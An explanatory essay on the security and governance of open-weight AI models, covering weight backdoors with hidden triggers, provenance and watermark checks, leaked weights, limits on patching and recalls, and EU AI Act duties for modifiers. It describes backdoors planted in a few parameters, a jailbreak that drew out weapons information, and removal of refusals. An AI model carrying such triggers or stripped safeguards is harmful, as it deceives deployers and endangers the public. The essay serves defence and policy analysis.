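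In *BadEngram* (2026), Fogel, Cohen and colleagues at Pillar Security and Fujitsu changed 0.019% of the parameters of a much larger model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. They trained a separate version for each of two sets of harmful requests. The versions gave harmful answers to 47.8% and 64.0% of the requests when a trigger was present, and to 0.9% and none without it. All the changes were in a memory component that some newer models have, so a recipient who verified only the rest of the model would find nothing wrong. A manifest that covers every file would expose the change, and Fogel and colleagues supply a program that detects it before the model loads.

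Microsoft's researchers planted a backdoor by changing fewer than ten neurons, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). Something as ordinary as a change of date could trigger it. Microsoft had not seen criminals use the technique.

These results support the recommendations in a joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA, which Scovetta (2026) announced on 16 October in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior", according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. A company should use a signature to confirm that it has the published file before testing what the model does. If the model has no signature, the company should record its integrity as an open risk. Behavioural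 tests can't replace the signature check because they only sample a file's behaviour and don't identify the file. The paper adds that a modified copy with weaker safeguards may perform its tasks as well as before, so good benchmark scores are no evidence that a copy is unmodified.

A model's behaviour still needs testing afterwards. NVIDIA and Microsoft sort possible harms into five categories and 30 narrower types. In December NVIDIA built this list into a set of testing tools called Model Risk Bench, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*.

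A recipient who has the original can also look for a backdoor by comparing the weights. Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after each update. Honest fine-tuning usually makes small changes throughout the weights, while the Microsoft backdoor made large changes in a few places. But a backdoor added through ordinary training may spread its changes just as widely, which would make the comparison much less informative.

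Modified copies are harder to detect without the original. A scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 searches a model's files for likely triggers, but it works best on backdoors that always produce the same output, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026). Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents can spot suspicious edits. Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at Exabeam, objected in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft's article gave no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. He added that agents that catch experimental edits may not catch an attacker who designs around them. Until someone publishes the missing figures, a clean scan is weak evidence that a model hasn't been tampered with.

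### Why a phone can refuse software and a GPU can't

A locked phone has its manufacturer's public key built into the hardware. When the phone starts, it checks the signature on its operating system, which then checks the signature on each app. The phone won't run anything that fails, and the owner can't easily switch the check off.

An ordinary graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models, may check the signature on its own built-in software, but it treats weights as data and processes whatever its owner loads. Similarly, a phone blocks unsigned apps but displays any photograph.

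Recipients choose whether to run the separate program that checks a model's signature, and CoSAI leaves each of them to decide which identities to trust. A hospital that wants the original model has good reason to run the check, but someone who wants a copy that doesn't refuse requests will skip it, and the model will still run. A developer can enforce signatures on machines it controls, as the SL5 draft requires for code inside enclaves, but not on other people's computers.

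A chip maker could try to build GPUs that accept only signed weights. The GPUs would have to distinguish weights from the other tables of numbers they process, and somebody would have to decide which of the more than two million public models to sign. GPUs already in use would still run unsigned weights.

### Finding the parent from the weights

When a derivative has no label, its weights often reveal its parent. Two models trained separately start from different random numbers and end up with very different weights, even if they give similar answers. Fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so a derivative's weights remain close to its parent's.

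Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, tested this on small networks and on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Every true descendant scored higher than every unrelated model (an AUROC of 1.0), including descendants that had been fine-tuned, merged with adapters, pruned or quantized. Distilled models counted as unrelated, which is correct for a test of weight ancestry.

A dishonest maker can also change a model's weights without changing its answers, for example by reordering the units in a layer. Such changes weakened or defeated other methods of comparing weights but left Thakur and Khoury's score unchanged. In a test on public checkpoints, their method correctly separated three relatives of Llama 2 from seven unrelated models. This result is encouraging, but a method with a 26% error rate would still get all ten right about one time in 20 (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

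Merged models have several parents, and Bin Adil and Aamir can estimate how much each contributed. Suppose a particular weight is 0.10 in one parent, 0.30 in the other and 0.18 in the merged model. If p is the first parent's share, then

0.10 × p + 0.30 × (1 − p) = 0.18

which gives p = 0.6. Repeating this at many positions averages out rounding and the irregularities of particular merging methods. For one merge with published settings, the estimated shares were within 0.011 of the true ones. The method needs samples from the candidate parents, so it can't identify a parent that nobody has published.

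### Finding the parent from the answers

An investigator can only send questions to a suspected derivative that runs behind a service. Investigators usually compare its answers with those of a candidate parent to see whether the two agree more closely than unrelated models do. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), precision (the share of reported matches that were correct) was at or just below 100% when the testers already had a suspect, depending on which wrong parents they included. Such tests produce more missed matches than false ones. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a recall of about 89% for an earlier pairwise test, which means it missed roughly one true pair in nine. The newer method compares all the candidates together to detect weaker resemblances, and its results are competitive with those of methods that need the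 weights.

Similar answers can also come from similar training data. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which NVIDIA built on Qwen weights. For each Nemotron model, the paper found the most similar models in a large catalogue and counted how many belonged to the Qwen family.

| Nemotron models built on | Qwen share of closest models, by weights | Qwen share of closest models, by behaviour |
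|---|---|---|
| Qwen weights | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama weights | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the right order. But the models with NVIDIA's own weights behaved more like Qwen than the average model in the catalogue did, although their weights showed no such resemblance. One possible reason is that NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data. Chang and colleagues treat similarity as evidence of descent, not proof. These averages also describe groups, so they can't establish which model a particular copy came from.

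### Planted fingerprints and watermarks

A developer can prepare for a dispute by marking the model before release. One method is to train it to give an odd reply to a secret question, which is technically a harmless backdoor. The developer can later ask a suspected copy the question, even through a hosted service. Further training may erase the backdoor, and once the developer reveals the question to prove its case, other people can train the reply away.

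A watermark is a faint pattern in the weights themselves. In a simple version, the developer adds a tiny amount ε to some weights and subtracts it from others, following a secret list of plus and minus signs. To test a file, the developer multiplies each marked weight by its secret sign and adds up the results. In an unrelated model they roughly cancel out. In a marked model the total is about

z = ε × √n ÷ σ

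standard deviations above zero, where n is the number of marked weights and σ is their typical size. If σ is 0.02, ε is 0.0001 and the developer marks a million weights, z is 5. An unrelated model would score that high by luck about once in 3.5 million tests.

Fine-tuning hardly changes this score because its adjustments are small and unrelated to the secret signs. Deleting half the marked weights at random lowers it from 5 to about 3.5. Merging the model in equal parts with an unmarked relative lowers it from 5 to 2.5, which an unrelated model would reach about once in 160 tests. The developer can compensate by marking more weights. Marking 100 million would give a score of 50 before merging and 25 after. Reordering the model's units is more damaging because the secret signs no longer line up with the right weights, so the developer has to undo the reordering before testing the file.

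The UK AI Security Institute expects people to get around both parentage tests and watermarks with some effort, but still considers them useful, as fingerprints are in criminal investigations. It thinks the main obstacle is getting the sites that distribute models to adopt them. These sites already hold the files and most of the models they were likely derived from, so they could check uploads automatically.

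Even a low error rate would produce many false matches across thousands of uploads. Suppose a site searches 10,000 uploads for descendants of one model, and 100 of them are descendants. A test that finds 89% of the descendants and wrongly flags 1% of the other uploads would produce 89 correct matches and 99 false ones. The site would need a second test, or a person to review each match, before relabelling any model.

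## Patching, withdrawing and assigning responsibility for modified copies

A developer may be able to identify a copy of its model without being able to repair it. In 2026 the security company Mindgard took a week to get Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, to ignore its restrictions and produce dangerous information about explosives and chemical weapons. Mindgard told Moonshot AI about the flaw but had heard nothing back when CBS News reported the case. Even a quick response would have protected only some copies, because a developer can soon add a filter to its own service but can't install one on the computers of people who have downloaded the weights.

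### Who can repair which copies

| Where the flawed model is | Who can patch it | Who must agree | Which copies stay unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer | Nobody else | Customers' fine-tuned versions, until the developer repairs or retires them |
| Cloud partner | The developer supplies the fix and the partner installs it | The partner, under its contract | Any version the partner hasn't replaced |
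| Published weights | Anyone, for their own copy | Each holder | Every copy whose holder does nothing, and most derivatives |
| Stolen weights | The thief | The thief | The stolen copy and everything made from it |

A developer with a cloud partner should settle in advance how quickly the partner must install an urgent fix and whether it must switch the model off on request. Negotiating these terms after someone has found a flaw delays the response when speed matters most.

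Tse and colleagues point out that once weights are published, a repair works only if downstream developers choose to adopt it. Their choice depends largely on whom the flaw hurts. Most software patches protect the person who installs them, so they spread fairly well even when nobody enforces them. Likewise, a hospital whose chatbot leaks patient records has a strong reason to install repaired weights. But a patch that strengthens a model's refusals protects other people from its user, so someone who uses the model to write malware has no reason to install it.

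Derivatives make the job larger. Suppose W is the original model, R the repaired version and F a company's fine-tuned copy of W. The company could repeat its fine-tuning on R, or it could try adding the repair directly:

F + (R − W)

The addition needs no training data and little computation, but it is reliable only if the repair and the fine-tuning don't interfere. If both changed the same behaviour, the repair may fail or the model may work badly, so the company has to test every repaired version again.

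Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in their October guidance that new weights may arrive well after a new threat appears. According to Help Net Security, they advise companies to keep other controls they can change quickly, such as input filters, output moderation and request limits. They also recommend watching for newly reported weaknesses and misuse techniques, because attackers may act on the same information. This is sound advice for an honest company, and it leaves most of the repair work to the company rather than the developer.

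### Forced updates, revoked certificates and recalls

A developer can force an update only through software that the user can't easily replace. A developer could publish its weights with a program that checks for updates, but anyone could load the same weights into a different program. Forced updates can work on sealed machines that a developer might install at a customer's site, because those machines run only software the developer has signed.

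Revoking a certificate has a similar limit. In 2011, browser makers stopped accepting certificates from DigiNotar, a Dutch company, after an intruder used its systems to issue false ones. A few browser makers could protect most internet users because browsers check certificates automatically. A model's publisher can also announce that nobody should trust a signed release. Companies that check signatures would then reject it, but an ordinary GPU would still run it.

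Sigstore's certificates expire too quickly for there to be anything to revoke, so the publisher would have to circulate a list of the bad files' hashes instead. The list would miss every derivative, because each has a different hash.

The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model. For a hosted model, the provider can comply by switching it off. For an open-weight model, the provider can delete its own download page and ask other people to delete their copies.

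Withdrawing a model's weights achieves little once people have downloaded them. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published the weights of WizardLM-2, then withdrew them within about a day because the researchers had skipped a required toxicity test. By then people had downloaded the files, and some uploaded them again, so the model remained available.

Google had a similar problem in November 2025 with Gemma, its family of open-weight models. US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented a serious criminal allegation against her. Google removed the model from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models, but kept it available to developers. This made Gemma harder for casual users to reach but did not affect copies already downloaded.

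### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

Meta announced its first LLaMA models on 24 February 2023, in four sizes up to 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights to approved researchers for non-commercial use. About a week later, somebody posted the weights as a torrent. People downloading a torrent pass pieces of the file to one another, so there is no central server for a company to shut down.

Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process but defended its way of releasing the model. It also sent takedown requests to sites that hosted the weights or tools for downloading them. Some of those pages disappeared, but the torrent continued to circulate. Some researchers tried to respect Meta's terms by publishing only the differences between their fine-tuned weights and the originals, so that users had to obtain LLaMA separately. However, anyone with the leaked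 copy could rebuild the fine-tuned model. In July, Meta let almost anyone download the weights of LLaMA's successor.

The French company Mistral responded differently to a leak in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was a compressed and watermarked copy of an older Mistral model, and that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Mensch did not publicly demand its removal, but suggested on the model's page that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral. The copies stayed online, and other people converted them to new formats and merged them with other models.

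Neither company recovered its weights. Mistral lost less from the leak because the model was already old and the company was preparing better ones. Its watermark could help trace where a copy came from but could not disable it. Losing a frontier model with dangerous capabilities would be worse, because a thief could keep using it for harm long after it had lost its commercial value.

Takedown requests work best against a known company that hosts a known file. They usually rely on copyright, and it is uncertain whether copyright protects weights, since a training program rather than a person sets the numbers. Takedowns are also slow compared with downloading. If a file stays up for six hours and people complete 50 downloads an hour, 300 copies remain after the takedown, and anyone who has one can upload it again.

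### What a licence can forbid

A licence lets a developer forbid harmful uses of copies it doesn't hold, but to enforce the licence, the developer has to learn about a breach and find someone to sue. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) cite allegations that Chinese users adapted Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited. They conclude that ease of access to the weights matters more for governance than legal restrictions on their use. Tse and colleagues add that the original model's restrictions often disappear when people upload derivatives, so later users may never see the terms.

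European law also gives developers a reason to keep their licences permissive. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence qualifies only if it lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, so a ban on commercial use disqualifies it. The developer may still include proportionate terms against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights.

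A clause against removing safeguards is harder to reconcile with the guidelines, because it restricts a kind of modification, which they describe as an unrestricted right. A developer could instead prohibit the dangerous uses that removal makes possible. Either clause would do very little against an anonymous person who has already decided to break the law. A licence is more useful against a business with assets and a reputation to lose, such as a company selling access to an altered model.

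### Model hubs, hosts and cloud providers

Tse and colleagues see model hubs and the companies that run models for others as the main remaining points of control after a model is published. They recommend that these businesses check who their customers are and monitor use, but the businesses differ greatly in what they can see and stop.

A hub can remove a page, label a derivative, or require users to identify themselves before downloading. In 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an extremist section of the forum 4chan. But 10a Labs found more than 12,000 pages on Hugging Face for models with their safeguards removed, which suggests that the site doesn't ban such models as a class. Its enforcement therefore seems to depend on what a model is for and what people complain about.

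Enforcement at one hub can also lead users to move files to another. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, the image-model sharing site Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people. In July, 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face. Most were small files that anyone could copy in minutes. The ban still deprived the models' makers of an audience and a source of income, which may discourage people who make them for money.

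A company that sells access to a model on its own machines has much more control. It can add filters, install repaired weights, keep records and ban customers, just as the original developer could with a hosted model, but it has to be willing to take these steps. The service that 10a Labs described sells access to uncensored models because its customers don't want filters, so regulators or the service's suppliers would have to pressure it to act.

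Cloud providers supply those machines and can suspend customers for breaking their terms, but they usually don't inspect what runs on the bare servers they rent out. Confidential computing would make inspection even harder, because the encryption that stops a provider from copying a developer's secret weights also stops it from noticing that another customer is running a model without safeguards. The provider can still identify each customer and measure how much computing they rent. These checks are most useful for the largest models, since someone who needs dozens of advanced processors has fewer places to rent them than someone who needs one.

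### Who is responsible for a modified model

Under the EU's AI Act, most duties for a general-purpose model fall on its "provider". According to the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that uploads its model to somebody else's repository remains the provider, and the host doesn't take over its duties. When a customer fine-tunes a model through a service, it may be unclear whether the customer or the service has modified it. The Commission says control of the weights could be a deciding factor.

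The duties cover models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, whether for money or for free. A hobbyist who uploads an altered model may therefore have none of these duties.

A modifier can also take on duties because of how people use the model. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that someone whose changes produce a "high-risk" system may become its new provider. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, give the example of a company whose personnel department starts screening job applicants with ChatGPT. The company can take on these duties without changing any weights. Most of these duties have not started yet, because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, as Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) notes.

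Hacker and Holweg argue that, for damage claims under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a model should count as its manufacturer. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it exempts free software supplied outside a commercial activity. To work out who caused a harmful answer, they suggest keeping the base model and running the same test on it and the modified copy. If only the modified copy fails, that is evidence that the modifier caused the problem. The original developer could still be at fault if it didn't warn adequately about known limitations.

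California considered leaving more responsibility with the original developer. Its bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care over derivatives too, unless another party had spent at least $10 million on fine-tuning. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Such a rule gives developers a strong reason to test how their models behave after tampering, but it also holds them responsible for copies they can't see or change. Tse and colleagues still consider it unsettled who is responsible for harmful modifications.

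### The Commission's one-third rule

The AI Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider. The Commission's guidelines set the test as a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator of such a change, they use computation:

computation used for the modification > ⅓ × computation used to train the original

The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier cost estimate took 8.4 × 10²³ operations to train, so its threshold is 2.8 × 10²³ operations. The next table uses the same prices and formula.

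| Change to the model | Operations | Rental cost | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | $23 | 0.0015% |
| Further training on 10 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²¹ | $23,000 | 1.5% |
| Further training on 667 billion tokens | 2.8 × 10²³ | $1.6 million | 100% |

The threshold is about 67,000 times the computation for the ten-million-token fine-tune. That fine-tune is more than enough to remove a model's refusals, and direct editing uses even less computation. A compute test therefore misses nearly everyone who removes safeguards with little computation.

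If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines use a third of 10²³ operations for most models and a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk. The lower figure is almost 8,000 times the number of operations used in the small fine-tune.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the threshold was deliberately set high so that most people who adapt models can do so without taking on a provider's duties. The threshold is a fraction of the computation used to train the original model. This treats large and small models alike, because training on the same data takes more computation with a larger model. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would meet the threshold at first and that it might change its approach as the technology develops.

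Crossing the threshold also brings only limited duties. A new provider has to document only its own changes and training data. It has to assess and reduce systemic risk only if the model poses such a risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The model in the example is well below that, so somebody could spend $1.6 million making it more dangerous and have few duties beyond documentation, unless the Commission designated the result as a systemic risk.

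The one-third figure is an indicator and doesn't bind the courts. The Commission could argue that a modification below that figure had significantly changed a model's systemic risk, though its FAQ describes the figure as the specific condition for becoming a provider. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative answer.

The FAQ still gave the rule in April 2026. Mayer Brown's July update gives both April and July 2026 as dates for guidelines on general-purpose models, so a company close to the threshold should check for a newer text. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes further answers from the Commission's AI Office, in which a modifier's duties depend on how much it changes the model and on operational control.

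Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some covered security and the monitoring of models after release. The requests went to model providers, so they don't yet show how the Office would treat someone who modified another company's model.

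### Judging a modification by changed behaviour

Hacker and Holweg would keep the compute threshold but add a "consequence scan", a structured look at what could go wrong. A modifier would become a provider if either test showed a major change. Fine-tuning on ordinary industrial data would normally pass the scan, but fine-tuning a chatbot on hate speech would fail it, however little compute it used. They justify the scan partly by emergent misalignment, which even a little fine-tuning can cause.

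Another approach is to measure the change directly. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, proposes comparing either the original and modified models' abilities or their answers to the same questions. Where this costs too much, testers can use proxies such as the amount of data and the type of fine-tuning, once experiments have established how well these predict changed behaviour. The study leaves policymakers to set the threshold at which a modified model counts as new.

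The choice of questions would decide whether such a test catches the removal of safeguards. Dombrowski and colleagues found that removing refusals leaves a model's knowledge almost intact, so the two models would get almost the same exam scores but respond very differently to dangerous requests.

A behavioural rule would also apply to people who meant no harm. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safeguards by accident, so a small company might become a provider without knowing it unless it tested every fine-tuned version. Regulators could reduce this burden by supplying a short standard test and asking for a full evaluation only after a poor result. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that original developers will soon be able to predict how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model, so the modifier would have to run the test.

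A short test of refusals would reflect the danger better than a compute threshold alone. It would mainly improve the conduct of businesses that regulators can find, because an anonymous uploader can ignore a rule based on this test as easily as one based on compute.

### Restricting or staging open releases

Since developers can do little after publishing a model, some people would restrict publication itself. Özcan and colleagues argue that how openly a model is released should depend on how far its developer can show it has reduced the risks. They don't accept the absence of a catastrophe so far as evidence that open release is safe, because nobody systematically tracks misuse and a model can't be recalled once it is found to be dangerous.

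In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies opposed prohibition but accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". According to CBS News, they cited the needs of defenders and also argued that openness lets outsiders discover and fix vulnerabilities. The argument is stronger for discovery than for fixes, because researchers with the weights can examine a model far more closely than a customer can, but a fix reaches only the people who install it. Anthropic, whose chief executive disputed part of the case for openness, didn't sign.

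Both sides have commercial interests. Several signatories sell chips or cloud services that people use to run open models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. The arguments therefore have to be judged on their merits. The strongest argument against a ban is that it would deprive many honest users of real benefits. Researchers would lose access to models' internals, and hospitals or governments that can't send data abroad might have no good alternative. A ban in one country would also leave developers elsewhere free to publish. The strongest argument for restriction is that a single mistake with a sufficiently dangerous model would be permanent.

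Staged release is a compromise between these positions. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A developer would publish green-zone models, offer yellow-zone models through limited or gradual access, and suspend the release of red-zone models. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer has to depend on hubs, hosts and wider defences.

Each stage before publication gives the developer time to find flaws it can still repair everywhere. Suppose users of a hosted model would take 60 days on average to discover a particular serious flaw, with the same chance of discovery each day. The chance that they find it within t days is

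1 − e^(−t/60)

which is 39% for a 30-day stage and 78% for 90 days. A longer stage finds more flaws but delays the benefits of publication, and a competitor may publish a similar model in the meantime. Ordinary customers are also unlikely to discover what happens after tampering, because they can't change the weights. The developer needs separate testers with full access for that.

In a staged release, how testers get access matters as much as how long each stage lasts. LLaMA was released only to approved researchers under restrictive terms, but because they received the weights file, it leaked after about a week. A developer that wants to be able to withdraw a model has to keep the weights on machines it controls during the early stages and let testers work with them there.
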